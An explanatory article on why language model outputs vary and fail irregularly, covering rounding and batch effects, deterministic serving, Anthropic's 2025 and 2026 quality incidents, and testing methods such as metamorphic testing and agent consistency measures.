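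Voting can also make a model more sensitive to wording. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with wording A and 30% with wording B, and always gives the same wrong answer when it fails. Taking the most common answer from 11 runs makes it right almost every time with wording A but only 8% of the time with wording B, which widens the gap from 60 percentage points to 92. Splitting the runs between the two wordings would work better for users who chose wording B, because the average chance of a right answer per run would be 60%.

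### Why the order of addition matters

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different text because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round each sum.

Language models commonly use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, or BF16. The next number after 1 that it can represent is about 1.0078, so it rounds anything in between to one or the other. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

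- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 starts with 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result, about 1.0043. But FP32 also rounds, and the last digits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depend on the order of addition. A language model adds up thousands of products for each number in a hidden state, so such differences have many chances to arise.

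### How other users' requests affect the result

Yuan and colleagues say the order could vary because the many processors inside a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, finish their work at unpredictable times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause.

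The post's evidence is a test in which a GPU multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. The operations a model needs to compute its next token hardly ever add numbers in whatever order the processors finish.

Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, because this makes better use of the GPU, and the size of the batch varies. A large batch has enough complete sums to keep every processor busy, but a small one would leave some processors idle if the sums were kept whole. The software may therefore split each sum into parts, give the parts to different processors and add up the results. For four numbers, the order of addition might be ((a + b) + c) + d in a large batch and (a + b) + (c + d) in a small one.

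When more people use the service, the batch grows and the software adds the numbers in a different order, which slightly shifts the logits for an unchanged prompt. If two tokens are nearly tied, this shift may change which one ranks higher. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests in the same batches, but no single user controls or sees other users' requests.

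Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two runs of the same prompt diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two runs continued from different text.

### An experiment with 1,000 identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model generated 1,000 tokens each time and gave 80 different responses, the most common of which occurred 78 times.

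All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Since the most frequent response appeared only 78 times, most of the variation must have arisen later.

Both continuations are true, because Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted differences in text, not errors, and the post doesn't say whether any of the 80 versions contained a false statement. The experiment does show that setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer.

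The remedy is batch invariance, which means that a request gets numerically identical results regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three types of operation that involve long sums so that they always add the numbers in the same order. For example, the usual method might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 when the server is quiet and use fewer parts when it is busy. The new method always uses parts of 256 terms, with the remaining 232 in the last part, so it splits the sum in the same places however busy the server is.

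With these changes, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, an unmodified server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the unmodified server.

### How often rounding changes the text

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues measured how often two tokens' logits are close enough for rounding to matter in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (September 2026). They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions and recorded the gap between the two highest logits at each of 2.6 million positions.

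The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but the gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions and below 0.001 at about one in 10,000. In BF16, moving the same model from one type of GPU to another changed the gap by a median of 0.063.

For small values, the share of positions with a gap below x is roughly ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17. The leading token changes if the shift exceeds the gap and favours the runner-up, which it does half the time. In a simplified version of the calculation by Cooper and colleagues, a shift of size s therefore changes at least one token in a response of L tokens with probability

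1 − (1 − ρs/2)^L

With ρ = 0.1 and s = 0.063, the chance at each token is about 0.3%. The table shows the effect on longer responses.

| Length of response | Chance that the text changes |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 3% |
| 100 tokens | 27% |
| 500 tokens | 79% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% |

These figures are probably somewhat too high. The full calculation, which uses the whole range of shifts, typically predicted about 1.5 times as much divergence as Cooper and colleagues observed. In their tests, between 31% and 100% of questions led to different text on at least two of three GPU types.

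The text changed less often on a single type of GPU. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the tests with questions grouped into different batches, 6% to 25% of response pairs differed in ten of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and none differed in the other two. The gap between the leading tokens was identical in both runs at 95% to 99% of positions, so the text had fewer opportunities to change.

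Rounding is therefore unlikely to change a short factual answer unless the model gave two answers nearly equal probability. It will often change the wording of a long answer, usually at a point where either of two words would do.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which think before answering, produce much longer text, so two runs have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely next tokens in these models often have very similar probabilities. They tested two reasoning models and two other models at temperature zero in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes.

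In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across setups. The standard deviation was 4.6 points for the other reasoning model and below 2 for the two non-reasoning models. In FP32, it was practically zero for all four.

The standard deviation of 9 points on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although over 90% of its responses differed in at least one token. Most of these differences either didn't change whether the final answer was correct or cancelled out across problems.

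The length of the thinking changed more. For the two reasoning models on AIME, the standard deviation of response length on the same problem was more than 9,000 tokens on average, compared with about 100 to 200 for the ordinary models. Part of this gap exists because the test allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. But users pay for tokens and wait for them, so unstable length matters even when the answer is the same.

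Rounding can also change the result of random sampling. Researchers often fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, so that they can repeat an experiment. But rounding can slightly change the probabilities, which can make the same draw select a different token. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over many runs and reporting the spread, or using FP32 when a researcher can do only one run at temperature zero.

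FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of responses differed between setups, and the model used 34% less memory than with FP32 throughout.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Operators of open-weight models can now choose repeatable output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced such a mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers. The mode builds on the post by Thinking Machines Lab, published weeks earlier. vLLM, another popular program, has adopted the same approach, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026).

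Making answers repeatable still slows a server considerably. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when it processed large jobs in deterministic mode. The mode also applies to every request in a batch. In one test, a server with 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but the rate for the whole batch fell to 415 when one of the requests required a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues suggest that this is why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and checking rather than for ordinary users.

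The LLM-42 method adds computation mainly to the requests that need reproducible output. The server first generates tokens in the usual fast way. It then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same, and compares the two versions. If a token differs, the server discards it and everything after it, and continues from the recomputed token. It sends tokens to the user only after checking them.

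This works because the fast method nearly always produces the right next token. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, responses generated in changing batches typically matched the reference for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, almost none of the tokens matched the reference at the same positions. Catching the first difference therefore prevents most of the others. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second with LLM-42.

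Both approaches assume that the hardware stays the same. Cooper and colleagues developed a method that also fixes the order of addition across three types of Nvidia GPU. In 11 of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark, every response was identical on all three. In the twelfth, the text differed for one question, but the final answer was the same. The method was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. However, all these tests used small models on single GPUs, whereas the largest models need many GPUs that also exchange and add up partial results.

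### Repeatable errors

Determinism makes an answer repeatable but does not make it correct. Cooper and colleagues found that their method's accuracy on each benchmark matched LayerCast's or differed by one or two problems, and they say their only aim was to remove noise. In one of Riasat's gene-ranking tests, a model returned only names that were not in the data in every run.

A deterministic service can also hide how uncertain a model is. If the right answer's logit is only 0.001 higher than a wrong answer's, an ordinary server will sometimes give the wrong one, which might alert an attentive user. A deterministic server will give the same answer every time the question is repeated exactly, even though a single extra space could change it. Repeatable output is most useful for testing, because a researcher who changes one word can be sure that any difference in the answer comes from that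 word.

### When the same question is not the same prompt

All of this assumes that the model receives the same text twice, but the service can change parts of the prompt that the user does not see.

Llama 3.2's standard format puts the date into the system prompt, so the same question gives the model a different input the next day. When Cooper and colleagues ran a series of tests over two days, the change of date raised the apparent difference between GPUs by up to 37.6 percentage points in cases that would otherwise have shown none. They had to fix the date before they could measure the effect of the hardware. A wrong answer caused by the date is a context-dependent failure, but it looks stochastic to the user.

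The service may also leave out part of the conversation. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. When a conversation is too long to fit, the service has to shorten or drop some of it. If it drops the user's message saying the question was about Manchester, the model could again interpret "the Boardwalk" as the club in Sheffield.

Other parts of the service can change between two identical questions. A search tool may return different documents, as it can when a search is reworded. A service may route simple-looking questions to a cheaper model, or send requests for the same model to servers that are configured differently. The developer may also update the model, its instructions or the software around it without telling users. Such changes are hard to see from outside, so the best evidence comes from developers' accounts of what went wrong.

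### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some of Claude's responses. On 17 September, Anthropic published a technical postmortem explaining the causes.

| Fault | Models | Period | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
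| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; removed from Haiku on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September | Not given |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers misdirected many more, and the share reached 16% during one hour on 31 August.

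About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect this many users because programmers send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after about 45 messages. But the requests were not independent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages usually went there too. As a result, some users had bad results repeatedly while others had none.

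The corruption came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programs contained obvious errors.

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Two parts of the calculation used different precision, BF16 and FP32, and could give different tokens the highest probability. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix this discrepancy and removed the workaround.

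This exposed another error that the workaround had been hiding. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inaccurate only for very unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could therefore work in one request and fail in the next, depending on what else the server was processing. Switching debugging tools on or off could also make the error appear or disappear. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

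### Why it took so long to find them

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation in late August. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault began, it reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a blog about AI, quoted a notice on 9 September in which Anthropic said it had fixed a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the bug.

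Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group of users first. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token does not always lead to a wrong answer. The benchmark results were noisy, and the company did not run its quality tests continuously on the servers that handled real requests. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

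A fault that affects few requests can be too small to detect in a benchmark score. Suppose, for illustration, that a benchmark has 500 questions and a model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the average score falls by only 0.64 points. One run of the benchmark could not reveal so small a drop, but a user whose whole conversation stayed on the wrong server would notice the failures at once.

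The reports conflicted because the faults affected different models and platforms at different times. On Amazon's cloud service, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests to Sonnet 4, and the corruption did not occur. One user could therefore accurately report Chinese characters, another poor code, and a third no change. Anthropic also did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August to that day's routing change, which looked routine.

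Some users suspected that Anthropic was running a worse model to save money. The company denied this and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it is compatible with the finding that load affects the arithmetic, because the resulting differences are accidental and don't systematically make answers worse.

### A different set of causes in 2026

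In April 2026, Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time after complaints about Claude Code and two related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they used. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) covered the complaints in *Fortune* on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its findings.

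Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again names three overlapping causes, but none of them lay in the weights or in the servers that run the model. They lay in the settings and text that Claude Code sends to it:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
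- On 26 March, it began to delete older thinking from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between uses of tools to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line on 20 April.

A service can change a prompt without the user's knowledge, as happened with the deletion bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation, so the next prompt includes the reasons for each change to a program. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug removed all but the most recent block of thinking on every turn that followed. Claude then repeated itself, made odd tool choices and seemed forgetful. A user who typed the same request in a new session would not have seen the problem.

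Anthropic's engineers also had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which suppressed it in most of the sessions they tested. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limit in the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, and only then found an evaluation on which both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lost 3%. Anthropic says the line hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing the line alone might have underestimated its effect.

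Anthropic says that this time it immediately confirmed that its servers and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, were working normally. In 2025, it had taken weeks to find the faults in that part of the system. The company had promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 incident, but its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first.

The 2026 changes also differed in that two of the three did what Anthropic intended. Lower effort made responses faster, and the length limit was meant to make them shorter. Anthropic had told users inside the program about the new effort setting, but most kept the default. A deployer can make the same kinds of change to its own product without changing the model.

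Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, examine the effect of individual lines, and gradually introduce any changes that might reduce quality. More of its staff will use the public version. It has also promised to explain product changes on social media and on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Users would then know when the service had changed, but not necessarily which settings and hidden text had produced a particular answer.

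## How these failures differ from conventional software errors

Anthropic's engineers could fix the faults of 2025 because they were in ordinary code. Programmers usually deal with such an error by establishing what the program should have done, reproducing the error, finding the code responsible, changing it, and adding a test that will fail if the error returns. Each of these steps is difficult when the error is a wrong answer from a language model.

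For comparison, take a program that calculates dates and contains the line

`leap = (year % 4 == 0)`

The % sign gives the remainder after a division, so this line treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. If a user asks for the day after 28 February 2100, the program returns 29 February 2100, a date that will not exist.

### What counts as correct

The program should follow the Gregorian calendar, in which a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. This rule covers every year, including those nobody has tested, and it shows that the faulty line gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400.

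No comparable rule covers a language model's answers. A tester can record "Oasis" as the right answer to the question about the Boardwalk, but would need a separate entry for every other question users might ask. In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and other engineers at Google point out that people turn to machine learning precisely when they can't write the behaviour they want as program logic without relying on data.

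Even a single entry can require judgement. The tester has to decide whether "the Clash" counts as a mistake, given the Sheffield club of the same name, and whether "Which Boardwalk do you mean?" is an acceptable reply. Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact with an ambiguous question and kept about 2,200 of 5,000 candidates.

Other test sets contain mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in one benchmark because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions.

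Without a general rule, developers specify the behaviour they want indirectly, through training examples and a score on questions kept out of training. That score may not be enough, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, even with the same design and training examples. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. For example, x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 both satisfy x + y = 10, but they give different values for x − y.

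D'Amour and colleagues trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In all four areas, some models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, did equally well on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently in stress tests. These tests examine particular conditions that may arise in use.

With underspecification, a model's faults depend on chance, whereas every model would pick up a flaw in the data. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones, and training it again on the same pictures would probably produce the same fault.

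Training a language model twice could therefore produce two versions with the same benchmark score, even though one names Oasis under every wording and the other only under some. The study predates today's chat assistants, and training a leading model several times to measure the effect would be very expensive. But the problem can arise whenever developers choose a model by its average score, because models with the same score can still differ in behaviour the benchmark does not measure.

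### Making the failure happen again

The date error occurs every time someone enters 28 February 2100, so programmers can reproduce it whenever they need to study it. The imaginary Model A gave a wrong answer to one wording of the Boardwalk question in three of ten runs. A programmer who tries that prompt once has about a 70% chance of seeing a correct answer, and might conclude that nothing needs fixing.

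Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often failures repeat. They reran about 99,000 failed tests from three models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, nine times each. Counting the original run, 28% of the tests failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. About 8% never failed again.

They conclude that irregular results are not a major concern. That is reasonable for detecting failures, but a programmer trying to reproduce a failure could not rely on most of these tests to trigger it every time. The figures also overstate how repeatable failures are, because a test that always fails was certain to enter the sample, while one that fails in one run out of ten had only a 10% chance.

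Ordinary software also fails irregularly, which is the best reason to doubt the contrast. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) suggests that most errors in mature software are irregular. Gray calls an error that recurs on every retry a Bohrbug, because it is solid like the atom in Niels Bohr's model. He calls one that usually disappears on a retry a Heisenbug, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

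Testing removes most Bohrbugs before release. The errors that remain tend to depend on rare conditions, such as full storage, a counter that overflows or a brief hardware fault. Another common cause is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes reaches shared data first.

Gray could count both kinds in Tandem's software because its processes ran in pairs. If one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner repeated the operation. In the logs of the spooler, which queues print jobs, the partner also failed in only one of 132 cases. But this count covers a single component and only the faults that the software detected. A program with the leap-year error, for example, would return the wrong date without logging a fault.

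Conventional software tests can also be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. The usual causes are timing, tests that interfere with each other's data, network connections, random numbers and the clock. Suppose a test for the date program reads the clock, adds one day and compares the result with the date the program gives for tomorrow. If midnight falls after the test reads the clock and before the program does, the dates differ and the test fails, but it passes when the programmer runs it again.

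A language model's random failures resemble Heisenbugs, and its context-dependent failures at temperature zero resemble Bohrbugs with odd triggers. Irregularity alone therefore does not distinguish these failures from conventional software errors.

Gray's remedy, retrying, works less well for these failures, though. Tandem's processes checked their own data and stopped when they found an error, which triggered the retry. A model that names the wrong band usually gives no such signal. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. On one of the two benchmarks, recent models were no better than older ones at rating their successes higher than their failures.

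### Looking for the faulty line

The fault in the midnight example is easy to describe once found. The test and the program read the clock separately, and the test becomes reliable if both use a single reading.

Other irregular bugs can take much longer to find. The database specialist Bruce Lindsay, in an interview quoted in Open Query's *Interesting article on RDBMS & Heisenbugs*, says that a Heisenbug often disappears when a programmer turns on tracing, which records what the program does. Tracing can change the timing of processes or the layout of data in memory. But Lindsay also says that the behaviour is clearly incorrect. A defect somewhere in the system, such as a missing instruction, explains it.

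When a model answers "The Stone Roses", there may be no such defect. The program computes the logits and selects a token as its programmers intended. Even the rounding differences between batches follow the rules of the number format. Faults in the software that runs the model, such as those at Anthropic in 2025, are an exception.

In *From Untestable to Testable*, a column for software engineers, Terragni (2026) likewise writes that a failed test in conventional software leads to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a model's failure may lie in billions of parameters and in training data that the tester has never seen. A programmer can stop the date program after the faulty line and see that `leap` is true for 2100, when the calendar requires it to be false. A researcher with access to the weights can also read any number in a model's hidden states, but no rule gives its correct value.

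A model's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for a trace. Ismailov and Asanova took a programming problem about counting groups of characters and replaced "characters" with technical terms such as "morphemes". One model repeated the new term in its explanation, but its program still split the text at the spaces, as in the original problem. Overall, in more than half of the cases where the explanation changed markedly, the program still passed the original tests.

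### Repairing one answer

The programmer can correct the date program by replacing the faulty line with

`leap = (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0) or year % 400 == 0`

The two versions differ only for years that end in 00 and are not divisible by 400. The programmer therefore knows which years the fix affects and that the new line handles all of them correctly.

A deployer who wants a model to name Oasis has several options, but all of them can affect other answers. One is to add a line to the system prompt that states where Oasis first played. This would probably correct the answer, but it would also perturb the prompt for every unrelated question. Another is to add a filter that replaces "The Stone Roses" with "Oasis", but this would introduce errors into correct answers about the Stone Roses.

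The developer could also train the model further, but this changes weights that the model uses for other questions. Suppose a model has only two weights, and each question produces two numbers inside the network. The margin is the first number times the first weight plus the second number times the second weight. In this invented example, training on the Boardwalk question changes the weights from (0.4, −0.3) to (0.5, −0.1).

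| Question | Numbers inside the network | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk | (1, 2) | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second question | (−1, −3) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Third question | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The model now answers the Boardwalk question correctly and has a larger margin on the third question, but it gets the second one wrong.

Sculley and colleagues call this kind of dependence entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were writing about systems that make predictions from a list of input signals, not about chat assistants. If the typical values of one signal change, the importance of all the others may change too. Changing the learning settings or the selection of training data can also affect the rest of the system.

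Even improving one part of a system can make its results worse. If a model has adapted to a signal that was always slightly wrong, correcting the signal can make the model's predictions worse. In a system that combines several models, improving one of them can lower overall accuracy if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

An answer with a large margin should survive a small change to the weights, just as it survives most rewordings. But unlike the calendar's programmer, the model's developer can't list in advance which answers will change.

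### How many runs are enough

After the repair, the programmer adds a test that checks the program's answer for the day after 28 February 2100. If this test passes once, it will keep passing until someone changes the program or the system it runs on. A single correct answer from a model is much weaker evidence that the model will keep answering correctly.

If a model fails with probability q in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance that 100 runs all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs so many runs without a failure that a rate of 1% would produce this result at most 5% of the time:

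n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. The table gives the figures for other rates.

| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 100 runs | Failure-free runs needed to put the rate below this |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 2,995 |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, a tester needs roughly 3 divided by that limit in consecutive runs without a failure. For a limit of 1%, that is 299 runs, or 473 if the tester allows for one failure.

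Confirming very low error rates by testing alone is impractical. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US aviation authority aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and confirming this by testing would take about three billion hours without such an error. Engineers can also check conventional flight software against written requirements, but they have no complete set of requirements for a language model's answers and no comparable way to check its weights.

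The calculation also covers only the wordings that the tester sampled. Suppose 5% of users choose wordings that always produce a wrong answer, and the rest choose wordings that always produce the right one. A tester who runs one common wording from the second group 300 times will see no failures and may conclude that the failure rate is below 1%.

Testing ten wordings from randomly chosen users 30 times each also takes 300 runs, but the chance that none of the ten is a bad wording is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. With 300 randomly chosen wordings tested once each, the chance of missing the problem falls to about two in ten million. Even this result may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions or the service.

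### Testing without knowing the answer

A tester can easily try hundreds of wordings of one question, but testing thousands of questions also requires thousands of correct answers. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed for conventional software in 1998, avoids this requirement by checking whether the outputs for related inputs have the relationship they should. For example, a tester may not know the square of 7,391, but −7,391 must have the same square. If a program returns different results for the two numbers, at least one result is wrong.

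Cho and colleagues write the general rule as

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the program under test. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ stand in the relation R_i, the outputs must stand in the relation R_o. For the Boardwalk question, R_i could require that x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and R_o that the answers are the same. If the model answers "Oasis" to one and "The Stone Roses" to the other, the test fails, and the tester need not know which band is right. Other relations require the answer to change, for example when an edit replaces "max" with "min".

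The second input can also depend on the first output, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If the model names the Stone Roses, the tester can ask where the Stone Roses played their first gig. Any answer other than the Boardwalk contradicts its first answer.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from the literature and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 561,000 tests on three models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of the tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

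Many of these violations were false alarms: the researchers checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Sometimes the automatic edit had damaged the question, as when a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the program that compared the answers reported a violation even though both answers were correct. For instance, a model could correctly answer either "son" or "successor" when asked how Charles I and Charles II were related.

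Differences between runs can also cause a violation. A tester can measure how often this happens by sending the same question twice.

The method also misses many wrong answers. Cho and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could compare the two kinds of test. In about 27% of the tests, the answer to the original question was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. Metamorphic testing therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. It can be expected to miss persistent errors, because a model that names the Stone Roses under every wording gives consistent answers.

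In a further 11% of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Some of these failures were false alarms, but others were wrong answers to the edited question, which a conventional benchmark would have missed because it uses only the original wording.

Terragni recommends that teams start with five to ten relations for their own system and repeat the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the way they use it changes. False alarms matter less when comparing these results because they should be about as common before the change as after it, so a clear rise in the failure rate would suggest that something has become worse.

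### Testing agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and on the 26 airline tasks without known errors. They did each task five times with the original instructions and also received five paraphrases of them. In further tests, the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data.

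If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of the runs, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, because the score does not depend on whether the result is right. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Average consistency was low for all models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

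Five runs per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but they give little information about any one task. A model that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models did not offer this setting, so part of their inconsistency may come from sampling.

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats but differed considerably in how well they handled paraphrased instructions. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a paraphrase seems a smaller disturbance than a technical fault. They measure the effect of paraphrasing by dividing accuracy with paraphrases by the original accuracy and capping the result at 1. This is again a net figure, which can hide changes on individual tasks.

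*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) states that the ranking of agents also depends on the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge that scores them. It suggests splitting the variance in the scores to find out whether an agent is better in general or only on certain tasks. It also advises testers to examine everything an agent does during a task, because a harmful step may not show in the final result.

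Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from trial to regular use. To set these levels, an organisation has to decide how many failures it will accept. The programmer who corrects the leap-year error does not have to decide this, because the corrected line is right for every year.

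## What can be established about the cause of one wrong answer

Suppose a model wrongly answers "The Stone Roses" to the question about the Boardwalk. The user chose an odd wording, the fact is rare, a search tool added a page about Manchester bands, and the system sampled at random. All of these affected the text, but they may not all have caused the error.

Under a common definition, a factor caused the wrong answer if the answer would have been right had that factor been different and everything else stayed the same. The definition only works if we specify what the factor is changed to. If the factor is the question's wording, for example, the answer might have been right if the user had added "in Manchester" but still wrong if the user had replaced "gig" with "concert". An error can also have several causes, because changing any one of several factors might have prevented it.

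*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of causal reasoning. Association concerns patterns in existing data, such as whether odd wordings and wrong answers often occur together in a service's logs. Intervention concerns what happens to the error rate when a tester changes the wording. Counterfactuals concern whether a particular wrong answer would have been right if the question had been worded differently.

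People who ask about obscure clubs may also phrase their questions unusually, so odd wordings could go with more errors in the logs even if the errors are due to rare facts. An experiment that changes only the wording avoids this problem, but it measures an error rate over many runs and doesn't identify the cause of one error.

### A diagnostic sequence

An investigator can start by changing one thing at a time.

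| Change | If the answer becomes right | If it stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical prompt | The failure is at least partly stochastic | The cause lies in something all the runs share |
| Reword the question | The original wording made a difference | None of the new wordings avoids the cause |
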